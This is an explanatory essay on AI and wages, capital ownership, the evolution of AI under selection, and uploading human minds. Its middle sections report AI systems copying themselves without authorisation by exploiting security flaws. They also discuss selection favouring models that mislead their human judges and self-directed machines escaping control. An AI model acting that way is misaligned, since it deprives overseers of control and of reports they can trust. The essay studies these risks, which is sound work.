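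Workers would be in a stronger position if the economy could not run without them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares an economy in which some essential tasks stay human with one in which none do. In the first, workers move into the remaining human tasks, which limit how much the economy can produce, and labour keeps a stable share of income however good machines become at the other tasks. In the second, labour's share goes to zero and people's incomes depend on how much capital they own. On this account, workers could still be well paid after 95 per cent of essential tasks were automated, but could lose that pay once the last 5 per cent were automated too.

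A job can also still need a person when machines can do most of its tasks. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat a job as a bundle of core tasks that needs a person until machines can do all of them. If machines can do a random 90 per cent of tasks, 41 per cent of jobs with five core tasks still need a person. At 99 per cent, 5 per cent do. Average pay in the surviving jobs could hold steady or rise while total wages collapsed, so pay statistics for people in work might look reassuring until quite late.

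Edhan and Hellman focus mainly on people as savers. Workers put part of their wages into banks and pension funds, which help to pay for new machines. If automation destroyed wages too quickly, it could cut off some of its own funding. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from machine income alone can pay to maintain and extend automation, so the owners no longer need anyone else's money.

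In this model, breakaway can happen while people still do much of the work. Extra automation can bring it closer even while reducing total output, because it moves income from workers to owners, whose savings then pay for more machines. Investors who expect this may stop relying on workers' savings while those savings are still useful. People might therefore lose their bargaining power as savers before they lose it as workers.

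### Who would own the machines?

If nearly all income goes to the owners of machines, most people could be comfortable or poor, depending on who those owners are. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect a very small group to own nearly everything. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that wealth concentrates over time because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra capital used to lower its own returns and raise wages, just as a third hammer adds little when there are only two hands. Once machines can use the hammers, this effect no longer limits the concentration of wealth.

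Ownership is already very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 per cent hold 54 per cent of those shares and the poorest half hold 1 per cent. The poorest half have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which don't help run data centres. If all income came from capital, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

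They expect it to rise further, because the fastest-growing companies often stay private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. While a young company is growing fastest, usually only its founders, early employees and private investors share in the gains. Ordinary savers can benefit indirectly, for instance by owning shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, but that makes up for only some of what they miss.

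Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide, could keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be worldwide because robot factories that need no local workers could move almost anywhere.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks they treat an extreme case as if it were the likely one. He accepts that AI could push capital's share of income up to 70 or 80 per cent. For that share to reach 100 per cent while human work kept some value, investors would have to find it worthwhile to keep adding machines forever. Each new machine would have to earn enough to cover its loss of value and compensate the investor for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and investors want 3 per cent on top, the return must stay above 33 per cent however many machines already exist. If it drops below that,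 investors stop adding machines and workers keep a share of income.

This is a fair challenge to Restrepo too, since he assumes that compute keeps growing without asking who would pay for it. But the 33 per cent figure may exaggerate the difficulty. Hardware loses value quickly largely because next year's chips do more for the same money. Investors lose on the old chips, but each new pound they invest buys more compute than before, so total compute can keep growing. If chips stopped improving, these losses would stop too. Scarce land or energy, both of which Albrecht mentions, would be a more lasting obstacle.

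He also objects to the tax. If savers insist on a certain return, a tax on capital makes them save less until pre-tax returns rise enough to make up for it. People then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from avoiding it by moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it. The fall in wages matters most during the decades when wages are still a large part of income. At Trammell and Patel's endpoint, people would earn little from wages anyway, and the main drawback would be slower growth, which Trammell and Patel are willing to accept.

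Growiec and colleagues discuss a more direct remedy, universal basic capital. Everyone would hold a non-sellable stake in the machines, and the income from that stake would grow with the machines. They argue that a tax on the use of AI software would raise less and less revenue, because income would shift from the software to the computers and robots that run it.

### Would the owners keep what they own?

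All these proposals need a government that can collect the tax or protect the shares. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows if such a government exists, but asks why anyone should expect it to survive among machines that can multiply without limit. Trammell and Patel suggest that people who are no longer needed for production might keep some power because they could still cause destruction. Kulveit objected in the comments that an engineered plague would kill people but do little harm to a state that ran on machines. Such a plague would also give that state a reason to want fewer people at large.

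In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that human owners would do well by default. If AI systems earn no wages, their owners receive all the income from their work. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems would push their pay down to the cost of the compute they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. He expects great inequality among humans, but not the loss of everyone's wealth.

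In the discussion that begins with *Also very rough response*, one critic replied that the same reasoning would have reassured monkeys, since humans also tend to multiply until they can barely feed themselves. Davidson answered that the human economy was never set up to supply monkeys with anything, whereas machines would be working for human customers. That difference matters as long as humans remain the customers. Growiec and colleagues consider a future in which AI systems keep their earnings and buy machines of their own. For humans, this would be like foreigners owning a growing part of the country. People could keep everything they had while their share of the economy shrank towards zero.

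David Duvenaud doubts that ownership would be enough for people to keep income and power, and he gives two historical examples. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that before the Industrial Revolution the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs. Yet most of the new wealth went to other people, and as he understands it, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer. His second example is kings, who once owned everything but became figureheads.

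The landowners are the better comparison, since kings often lost their powers by force. Their example suggests that owning what is valuable now does not guarantee a share of what becomes valuable next. Kulveit makes a similar point about AI, citing Beren's *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would identify which ones to buy sooner than people would. Davidson replies that people could have AI invest for them, which the landowners could not. The landowners also fared tolerably well, and their disempowerment was only relative, since they lost their place at the top but kept their houses.

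Duvenaud thinks people might live in luxury for a long time before the machine economy had doubled enough times to make land or power scarce. Once they were scarce, a family living on an acre could look criminally wasteful to a society that could use the land to run millions of artificial minds. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep some small income forever. But losing property would be far more dangerous than it is today because, as one participant in the discussion with Davidson pointed out, a person who loses her savings can live on her wages only if there is still paid work.

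### The case of the working horse

Something similar has already happened to horses. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, more than ever before, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Railways and steam engines had taken over long-distance haulage and driving machinery, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled carts and worked in mines. Then the internal combustion engine arrived, and by 1924 there were fewer than 2 million. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 4.1 million in 1954, while the number of tractors rose from 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million, according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026).

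Horses still had plenty of work in 1900, after decades of steam power, but they later lost most of it to machines. We should therefore be cautious about using past wage growth to predict what happens when machines can also do the tasks still left to people.

The horses also show how Restrepo's guarantee can fail. There was always some wage at which an employer would have used a horse, but that wage fell below the price of the horse's feed. Growing feed takes land, and Restrepo's proof leaves out scarce land. Human wages could likewise fall below the price of food. Someone paid the equivalent of one unit of compute could live well if that unit bought a month's food, but would starve if it bought only a day's.

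But horses could not vote or own property, so they had no way to claim a share of the profits from tractors. Their owners also controlled their breeding, so their numbers fell when owners stopped wanting them, whereas people do not disappear when employers stop hiring. American horse numbers reached a low in the 1970s and then slowly recovered, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. By then, people mostly kept horses because they liked them. People can aim for something more secure than being liked. In rich countries they still earn most of their income from work, so while they have wages to save, they can buy the machines themselves or vote for a public fund that does.

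## Would natural selection favour machines over humans?

Natural selection may apply to AI systems in a way it did not to earlier machines. Tractors displaced horses because farmers bought them, but a tractor does nothing to make more tractors. People copy AI systems in enormous numbers, repeatedly change them and keep the versions that do well. If this is natural selection, the traits that spread will be those that help machines multiply, and those traits may not be good for people.

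Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, set out the modern form of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI development satisfies the conditions for natural selection, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. His critics have concentrated on the claim that selfish machines would follow, which is much harder to show than the fairly easy point that the conditions hold.

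### Do AI systems meet the conditions?

Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's definition of natural selection, which requires that individuals vary, that some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and that offspring inherit the difference. The definition doesn't mention DNA, and in *The Selfish Machine?* the philosophers Boudry and Friederich note that Darwin applied the idea to languages. To decide whether natural selection applies to AI, we need to check whether AI systems meet these conditions.

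A trained model is easy to copy because it is a file of numbers, and a company can run more copies by using more compute. People decide on nearly all of this copying, but *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) reports that AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions in some recent experiments.

Variation is also plentiful, because developers constantly retrain models, adapt them for particular customers and merge them. Some AI systems now produce variants of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, picks a program from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests whether the new version is worth keeping. An engineer can replace half of a design at once, with some idea of what the change will do, whereas DNA copying in animals and plants usually introduces at most about one error per ten billion letters each time a cell divides.

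A new model inherits data, methods and sometimes learned weights from earlier ones. Its developers may also borrow ideas from a competitor's model. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection is weaker when useful traits pass freely between lineages, because no lineage keeps its advantage for long. Models clearly differ in success, since companies give popular ones more compute and withdraw unpopular ones.

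AI systems in 2026 therefore meet all four conditions. Greyhounds do too, because the conditions hold whenever a breeder keeps the puppies she likes best, so we can't use them to predict which traits will spread. Boudry and Friederich, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, treat evolution as Darwinian by degrees. They place AI towards the less Darwinian end, mainly because intelligent designers foresee many of the changes and choose among the results.

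Selection can act on AI even though AI still depends on people to copy it, just as Butler's clover breeds even though it needs bees. Parasites also depend on their hosts and evolve very well, as bturtel points out in *Darwin's LLMs*. Dependence may still affect which traits succeed.

### Why selection might produce selfish machines

Hendrycks's argument depends on an unusual meaning of "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, defines selfish traits as those that expand the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. A system counts as selfish if it helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that happens to be harder to understand, even though the engineers asked for its help.

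By that standard, a machine could be selfish just by working so well that people stopped checking it. Gradual replacement would then involve a great deal of selfishness, even if no machine wanted power. Hendrycks also expects that evolved systems would act to preserve themselves and gain resources, a stronger claim that needs a further argument about which traits selection favours.

Hendrycks argues that animals evolve to help others only under special conditions. They may help relatives, who share their genes, or partners who will return the favour. Humans are not a machine's relatives, and a machine that surpassed them at everything might gain little from their favours. He therefore expects the systems that look after themselves to win. Software can also go through many more generations than people in the same time, so humans could not keep up by evolving.

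The argument is weakest where it claims that people would have nothing to offer. People currently supply the electricity and chips, and they decide whether to run a model at all. Whether selection favours helpful machines depends on how long people keep this control and whether they use it to reward helpful systems.

### Breeders and the wild

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (PNAS, April 2026), distinguishes two scenarios by who or what controls selection. Evolvable AI means AI systems that copy themselves with inherited variation, so that natural selection can act on them. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and those that copy themselves best become common.

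Steels is an AI researcher, and the other two are evolutionary biologists. Their evidence about open environments comes partly from digital experiments such as Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Although nobody gave the programs a goal, parasites evolved that exploited other programs, followed by parasites that exploited those parasites. Tierra ran safely inside a closed system, but it showed that very simple software can evolve to cheat.

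Evolvable AI might therefore become dangerous long before AGI. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which is far less intelligent than a dog but still manipulates the dog's behaviour. The researchers add that AI systems and people need some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually take what people need to live. They think this could begin a "major transition" in evolution, comparable to the origin of multicellular life. Biologists count only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026). Others have suggested that humans and AI might become a single evolving unit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation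 and Convergence*.

Müller and colleagues do not think breeding AI is safe either. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait makes the farm harder to run, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which might help a system escape their control. They also compare imperfect control with antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. They conclude that people must keep complete central control of AI reproduction.

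### Is AI already domesticated?

Boudry and Friederich reply that AI is being domesticated. They judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated because many choose their own mates, according to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*. AI systems reproduce when people want more of them, and customers, companies and regulators mostly want helpful, obedient systems. Even fierce competition between companies need not produce dominant machines, just as competition between dog breeders need not produce dangerous dogs.

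In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this to the examples in *Evolvable AI*. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, but people chose the programming tests that decide which versions survive. Anyone can copy and alter a published model, much as thousands of independent breeders bred dogs in many different directions. Some people may breed AI to be addictive or to attack computers. Boudry compares them with tobacco companies, which made cigarettes more addictive for profit. He would blame the resulting harm on the breeders rather than on blind evolution.

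He also points out that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI in general, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, and getting better at that gives it no new ability that could affect human control. An agent that writes software and operates other programs does gain such abilities as it improves.

The cigarette comparison is better, but it offers little comfort about gradual replacement. Tractors replaced horses even though humans fully controlled the tractors. If machines are domesticated, some humans will choose their traits, but those choices may be bad for most people, and competition may keep the breeders from choosing differently. A firm competing to sell the cheapest AI service may control every copy and still have to breed for low cost, just as the insurance firm in the earlier example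 had to drop its reviewers.

### What the biologists answered

Boudry condensed his criticisms into a comment in PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, and called Müller and colleagues' view of how close the danger is "overstated". They replied on 2 July 2026 that breeders can go wrong because they judge a complex system only by its visible behaviour, and that tests may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They also cited the experiments on self-copying, including some in which AI systems used security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. They accept that evolution didn't produce this ability, but think it could allow evolution to begin outside human control.

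Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that farmers bred animals by their visible traits for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. That is true, but one bad dog does a farmer limited harm. If a company runs a million copies of the same model, they may all have the same hidden fault. Breeding from visible traits is therefore riskier for AI than for dogs, even if the breeder has as much control.

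They also disagree about misleading behaviour by today's models. Müller and colleagues think deception could give AI systems leverage over people. Boudry thinks the models are imitating human writing, and points out that a deployed model doesn't leave more descendants by misleading someone. If anything, developers who notice the behaviour retrain the model. He is right that misleading people isn't yet an evolved strategy, but it could become one if people began to prefer, and therefore copy, the models that misled them.

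Their last disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which people shouldn't wait for certainty before preventing serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, because people lose the benefits of whatever they restrict. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels and the deaths from their pollution. But he accepts that catastrophic risks may deserve special treatment, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

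### Who controls copying?

Boudry and Friederich accept that very capable AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger. Müller and colleagues, in turn, accept that selective breeding by humans differs from selection in the wild. The two sides disagree about who controls the copying of AI systems now, and how easily people could lose that control.

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can stop making copies, but once it publishes the model, no single person can stop all the copying, although each copy may still have a human owner. Boudry regards this as the work of many breeders, and Müller and colleagues as the beginning of an ecosystem. The label matters less than whether anyone can stop a harmful variant from spreading. A dog breeder can refuse to breed a vicious dog but can't stop a neighbour from breeding one.

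In a letter titled *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest checking the whole system around a model for five abilities: creating new instances, passing on changes, producing variants, responding to selection pressure, and acting on its surroundings through tools such as browsers and cloud accounts. Developers would record each system's ancestry, and no system could obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. An auditor could then find out who controls copying in a particular case, instead of arguing about whether AI as a whole is domesticated.

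If some systems did escape, Boudry expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and security software, that neither side finally wins. But he and Friederich had earlier called most computer viruses a marginal case of natural selection because they copy themselves without mutating. Decades of coping with them are therefore weak evidence about programs that evolve. Boudry also observes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. A parasite that needs its host would die with it, but machines that could maintain themselves wouldn't need people to survive.

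### When dependence makes machines helpful

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people. Lo and Zhao (2026) model this idea mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They find that humans must not only be needed but also give more help to the AI systems that benefit them than to the others.

In the model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. A lineage is a group of instances that inherit the same tendencies, such as a family of models from one company. Each instance either uses all its resources to make more instances (self-directed behaviour) or uses some of them to serve humans (aligned behaviour), for example by helping to run public-health services. In a normal generation, aligned instances leave fewer copies because they have fewer resources left for copying.

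All instances of a lineage share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable them all. Humans may then restore some of them. If they mostly restore the aligned ones, helping people puts a lineage at a slight disadvantage in most generations but helps it recover after a disaster. A lineage then does best with a mixture of aligned and self-directed instances. Selection can produce this mixture without any machine understanding why it works, because lineages with a better mixture become more common.

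Leaving out any rewards that humans give in normal times, the growth rate of a lineage is

growth = p × log[h + (1 − s)H + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − cf)]

The share of its instances that behave in an aligned way is f, and the chance of a shared failure in any generation is p. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves m copies, and an aligned one leaves a fraction c fewer. After a failure, each instance recovers h copies through self-repair and another H if humans restore it. The accuracy s is the chance that humans restore an aligned instance. They restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so when s is 50 per cent they choose no better than chance.

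The first pair of square brackets contains the average number of copies after a failure, and the second contains the average in a normal generation. The logarithms account for compounding growth. A lineage that doubles nine times and then loses everything has nothing left, even though its average growth is high.

The aligned share that gives the fastest growth is

f = p/c − (1 − p) × [(1 − s) + h/H] / (2s − 1)

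or zero if this comes out negative, and one if it comes out above one. Lo and Zhao illustrate it with a failure in one generation out of fifty (p = 0.02) and aligned behaviour that costs a tenth of an instance's normal copies (c = 0.10). The table works out the formula for several levels of accuracy and self-repair.

| Human accuracy (s) | Self-repair compared with human repair (h/H) | Aligned share that selection favours |
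|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

Even if humans judge perfectly and machines depend on them completely, selection favours aligned behaviour only a fifth of the time. If the machines cannot repair themselves, humans have to be right more than about 86 per cent of the time to get any alignment. Below that, humans rescue so many self-directed instances that helping people brings machines no net benefit. Once self-repair reaches about a fifth of what humans can provide, even perfect judgement produces no alignment. Machines could therefore lose the incentive to help people while people were still much better at repairing them.

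Rewards in normal times are more promising. If humans are right 90 per cent of the time, they can make full alignment advantageous by giving each instance they reward an extra 12.5 per cent of its normal number of copies. Aligned instances then gain 10 percentage points more than self-directed ones on average, which offsets the disadvantage of being aligned. Customers' money could work as this kind of reward if they paid for what really benefited them. This gives some support to Boudry's view that a market can domesticate AI, but the model simply assumes that people can recognise a benefit.

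### How the arrangement could break down

A machine lineage might use resources for its own repair instead of for helping people. In the model, selection favours aligned behaviour as long as helping people gives more protection than self-repair for the same resources. Once self-repair gives more protection, the aligned share drops abruptly to zero. A gradual improvement in technology could therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour.

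Growth in the number of machines could have a similar effect. Suppose humans can restore only a fixed number of copies after a failure, so that doubling the number of copies halves the help available to each. In the case with perfect accuracy and self-repair at 0.10, doubling the AI population would cut the favoured aligned share from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent. This assumption is reasonable for repairs that use up hardware or an engineer's time, but less so for a software patch, which can fix a million copies with little more effort than one. Elsewhere in the paper, Lo and Zhao treat repairs as if they were software patches.

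People might also stop checking which AI systems are helpful. The checking is a public good, because everyone may benefit from it, including people who don't do it. In the model, humans who check spend effort that others save, so if everyone benefits equally, those who check leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear. They can survive only if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves, and usually only if many people are already checking, because a few people can't change which machines selection favours.

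This is probably the least realistic part of the model. People don't inherit a fixed habit of checking AI, and governments use taxes to pay for public goods such as food inspection. Free-riding is still a problem, though, because a country that pays for careful testing may also protect its neighbours, which gives each of them a reason to leave the expense to someone else.

### Some alignment may not be enough

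A lineage can carry on helping people while doing them more harm than good. In the model, human population growth equals its rate without AI plus

AI's influence × [f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm]

AI's influence rises as machines become more numerous relative to people. If that influence can grow without limit, and a self-directed instance does as much harm as an aligned one does good, at least half of all AI activity must be aligned for humans to survive in the long run. But in the case with a failure every fifty generations, restoration alone can never keep more than a fifth of it aligned. The human population could therefore shrink towards zero even if selection preserves some helpful behaviour.

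That outcome requires machines that can multiply quickly without human help. If they depend entirely on people for repairs, a falling human population leaves them more exposed to failures. Their numbers then fall too, which reduces the harm they do, so in this model they cannot drive humanity to extinction. This restraint, which Boudry also sees in parasites, disappears if the machines can repair themselves.

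Between these extremes, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations in which machines could repair themselves and a larger human population could offer more help. All of them began with the same numbers of people and machines, and with too little alignment for long-term human survival. In 52 per cent, human numbers and alignment rose enough within ten human generations to put people on a path of lasting growth. In one pair of runs, humans did well in the run with five AI failures in the first generation and died out in the run with only one. The additional failures had slowed the machines down and given people time to become more useful to them.

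Lo and Zhao also consider what would happen if people used direct control to make AI systems aligned and then lost that control. If helpful behaviour no longer brought any advantage and reduced a system's copies by 5 per cent each generation, the number of fully aligned systems relative to self-directed ones would fall by more than 90 per cent in 50 AI generations. An AI generation in the model is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, so this could happen within a single human generation. The change can be much slower where people still reward alignment to some extent. In three simulated cases, alignment typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to approach its long-run level. Machines could therefore look safe for centuries while moving towards a level of alignment too low for people to survive.

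Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the numbers. They assume that instances in a lineage behave independently, although real copies might coordinate. Most of their results also assume that each AI population has reached the mixture that selection favours. They don't derive AI's effect on the size of the human population from any account of jobs, income or food, and the machines in their model don't plan ahead. Companies and governments, which now make most of the decisions about copying AI, hardly appear in the model.

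Despite these limits, the model shows a gap in Hendrycks's argument, because competition doesn't have to favour selfishness while people can offer something valuable and direct it to the right machines. It also shows that Boudry's reassurance would no longer hold if machines learned to maintain themselves.

### When AI systems design their successors

AI systems increasingly help to design the next generation of AI, unlike farm animals, which don't design their calves even though a farmer chooses which of them breed. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies what happens if AI systems take over this design work while people continue to decide which designs receive compute. People would then control which designs are copied, but not how new designs differ from earlier ones.

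Harris starts from a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher about fitness, meaning the rate of reproduction. Without mutation, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If half of a population leaves one descendant each and the other half leaves three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. The next generation's average is then 2.5, because selection has increased the more successful type's share of the population from half to three quarters.

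This guarantee fails when systems design their successors. Harris represents the possible designs as a branching tree, with each program leading to the programs it might propose. One program could propose a slightly worse one, which proposes a worse one still. People can only choose among the designs that appear. If every program proposed only worse ones, average fitness would keep falling.

A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does, which Harris measures with a "lineage exponent". Suppose one program leaves three descendants, and every program after that in its line leaves only one. A second program leaves two, and so does every program descended from it. The first line is ahead by three to two after one generation but behind by three to eight after three. A company that chose models only by their present performance could easily pick the line that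 does worse in the long run.

Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of successors just like itself. Under these assumptions, the population does move towards the highest fitness it can reach. That would be good for people only if fitness matched what they wanted. Harris shows that if the two are merely correlated, and there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be for people, catastrophes can still happen when fitness is at its highest. If a system can also gain compute by misleading its human judges, selection favours both real ability and skill at misleading them.

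Harris therefore suggests allocating compute according to objective tests rather than human opinion. The Darwin Gödel Machine's programming tests are close to this, since they check whether a program fixes a fault. But much of what people want from an AI system has no such test, and a system could pass every programming test and still be harmful. Harris's model is also a first attempt, in which AI systems don't communicate with one another or change their designs in response to what people do.

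Faster evolution makes it more important to judge variants by the right standard. In a companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Lo and Zhao compare ordinary natural selection with two faster processes. In one, individuals pass on what they have learned. In the other, AI agents also create several variants of themselves and keep the best. These agents adapt fastest when learning works well enough. But if they judge the variants by a mistaken standard, trying more of them only leads the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection based on real results can eventually correct the mistake, but this may take a long time.

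## Could humans merge with machines instead of being replaced?

People would not need to outcompete machines if they merged with them. Bernal proposed this in 1929, and the idea now has three main versions. In the first, surgeons would replace a person's brain with electronics, one piece at a time. In the second, humans and AI systems would come to depend on each other so completely that natural selection would act on them as one organism. In the third, which is much more modest, people would keep working with machines because a person and a machine together do better than a machine alone.

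### Moving a mind into a machine

The best-known description of the surgery comes from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), which he condensed into an article, *After Life* (Moravec, 1989). The patient lies awake while a robot surgeon rests its hand on her exposed brain. Sensors in the hand record the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that produces the same signals as that layer of tissue. While the patient holds down a button, the program's signals override the tissue's, so she can check that she feels no difference. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the layer and starts on the next. Eventually her skull is empty, her old body dies, and she opens her eyes in a new one.

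Moravec had considered less drastic options. Moving a living brain into a robot body would not make its owner any cleverer. Genetic engineering would still leave people with neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second and could never keep up with electronics. He disliked the thought of living for ages while machines explained their discoveries to him in "baby-talk".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted a merger in which people keep their brains and add to them. In an interview with Science Friday, he stood by his forecast that by 2045 people will think partly in their brains and partly in the cloud. According to ZME Science, he expects this to multiply human intelligence a millionfold, possibly with the help of tiny robots in the brain's capillaries.

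Brain implants in 2026 do the much simpler job of reading signals from the brain and turning them into speech or computer commands. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has worked with more than 30 participants. In November US regulators allowed it to begin a trial that could lead to approval, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. An implant from the University of California, Davis, let a patient with the paralysing disease ALS speak with 99 per cent accuracy over two years of independent use, according to Constantin (2026) in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*.

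Kurzweil now advises Subsense, a company that wants people to inhale particles through which a magnetic cap could read and stimulate their neurons. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company is still experimenting on mice. None of these devices takes over the work of part of the brain the way Moravec's programs would.

### Would the new brain be conscious?

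An electronic brain might behave like a person without experiencing anything. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) argues that this is unlikely, at least if electronic parts replace the biological brain gradually.

Chalmers starts by assuming that a device can copy exactly how a neuron responds to its inputs. This might be false, since neurons may do things that no computer can simulate. If it is true, engineers could replace a patient's neurons one by one, and she would behave just as she would have without the replacements. She would still say that she was conscious. He then asks what could happen to her experience as the neurons are replaced.

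Her experience might vanish all at once, but then replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would make the difference between a full conscious life and none, which seems extremely unlikely. Or it might fade, so that halfway through she saw only in black and white while naming colours correctly and insisting that nothing had changed. She would be thinking clearly and yet be badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds that hard to believe as well, so he concludes that her experience would most probably stay as it was.

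This is not a proof. Some philosophers think only living tissue can be conscious, and they could accept that experience fades. The patient couldn't settle the matter, because under the argument's assumptions she will say the same things whether or not she is conscious. Moravec's button has the same weakness, since a patient whose experience was fading would still report that she felt no difference.

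Chalmers expects most people to stop worrying once they have friends and relatives with partly electronic brains who seem perfectly normal. He is probably right, but they would stop worrying even if he were wrong about consciousness. A whole population could therefore gradually have the operation, and nobody could tell whether it had destroyed their consciousness.

### Would it be the same person?

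Even if the new brain is conscious, it might belong to somebody else. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose doctors replace 1 per cent of his brain every month for 100 months. The argument that Dave survives has two premises:

1. Replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain never turns him into a different person.
2. If Dave is the same person after each month as he was before it, then he is the same person at the end as at the beginning.

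The second premise is hard to deny, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say which month's operation killed Dave. The steps could also be much smaller than 1 per cent, so replacing a single neuron might have to count as killing him, even though people lose neurons all the time.

The obvious objection is that similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand is still a heap when one grain is left. Survival might come in degrees, so that Dave survives each month almost completely but hardly survives all 100 months. Chalmers answers that the brain also replaces its own matter over the years, and we don't think this slowly kills us. That is a good answer to someone who thinks a person is a particular collection of atoms, but it is weaker against someone who thinks a person is a living brain, because ordinary turnover replaces living tissue with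 more living tissue.

Copying makes the question harder. Suppose a scanner records Dave's brain without harming it and starts up an electronic copy of him. The original Dave is still alive and has a strong claim to be the real one. If the copy isn't Dave, it is hard to see how killing the original would make it Dave. But doctors could also speed up the gradual replacement from months to hours and then to seconds, until it was almost the same as scanning the brain and destroying it at once. So there is one good argument that Dave would die in a destructive scan and another that he would survive it.

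Chalmers leans towards thinking the person would survive, but he would hesitate to try the procedure. He is reasonably confident of survival only if the replacement is gradual. Philosophers have disagreed about a similar case, a teleporter that destroys a person and rebuilds her from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that she would survive, and 31 per cent that she would die.

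In *Artificial You* (2019), excerpted in Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider uses the problem of copies to argue against "patternism", the view that a person is the pattern of computation in their brain. Her example comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable tumour, pays a company to scan his brain into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but he climbs out of the scanner still dying, while the android wakes up healthy. The man and the android both have the pattern, but they can't both be Jake. Schneider suggests that survival also requires an unbroken path through space and time, which the android lacks.

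Schneider thinks this requirement would rule out every kind of uploading. It does rule out scanning, but it allows electronics to take over inside Dave's skull, because they would follow the same path as his brain. A ship can likewise remain the same ship while its owners replace the planks. Schneider's warning about enhancement is harder to answer, because Chalmers's main argument covers only parts that do exactly what the old parts did. Such parts could save a dying patient, but apart from running faster, they wouldn't help the patient keep up with AI. To keep up, the patient would have to change, and Schneider thinks that after enough changes the patient might no longer be the same person.

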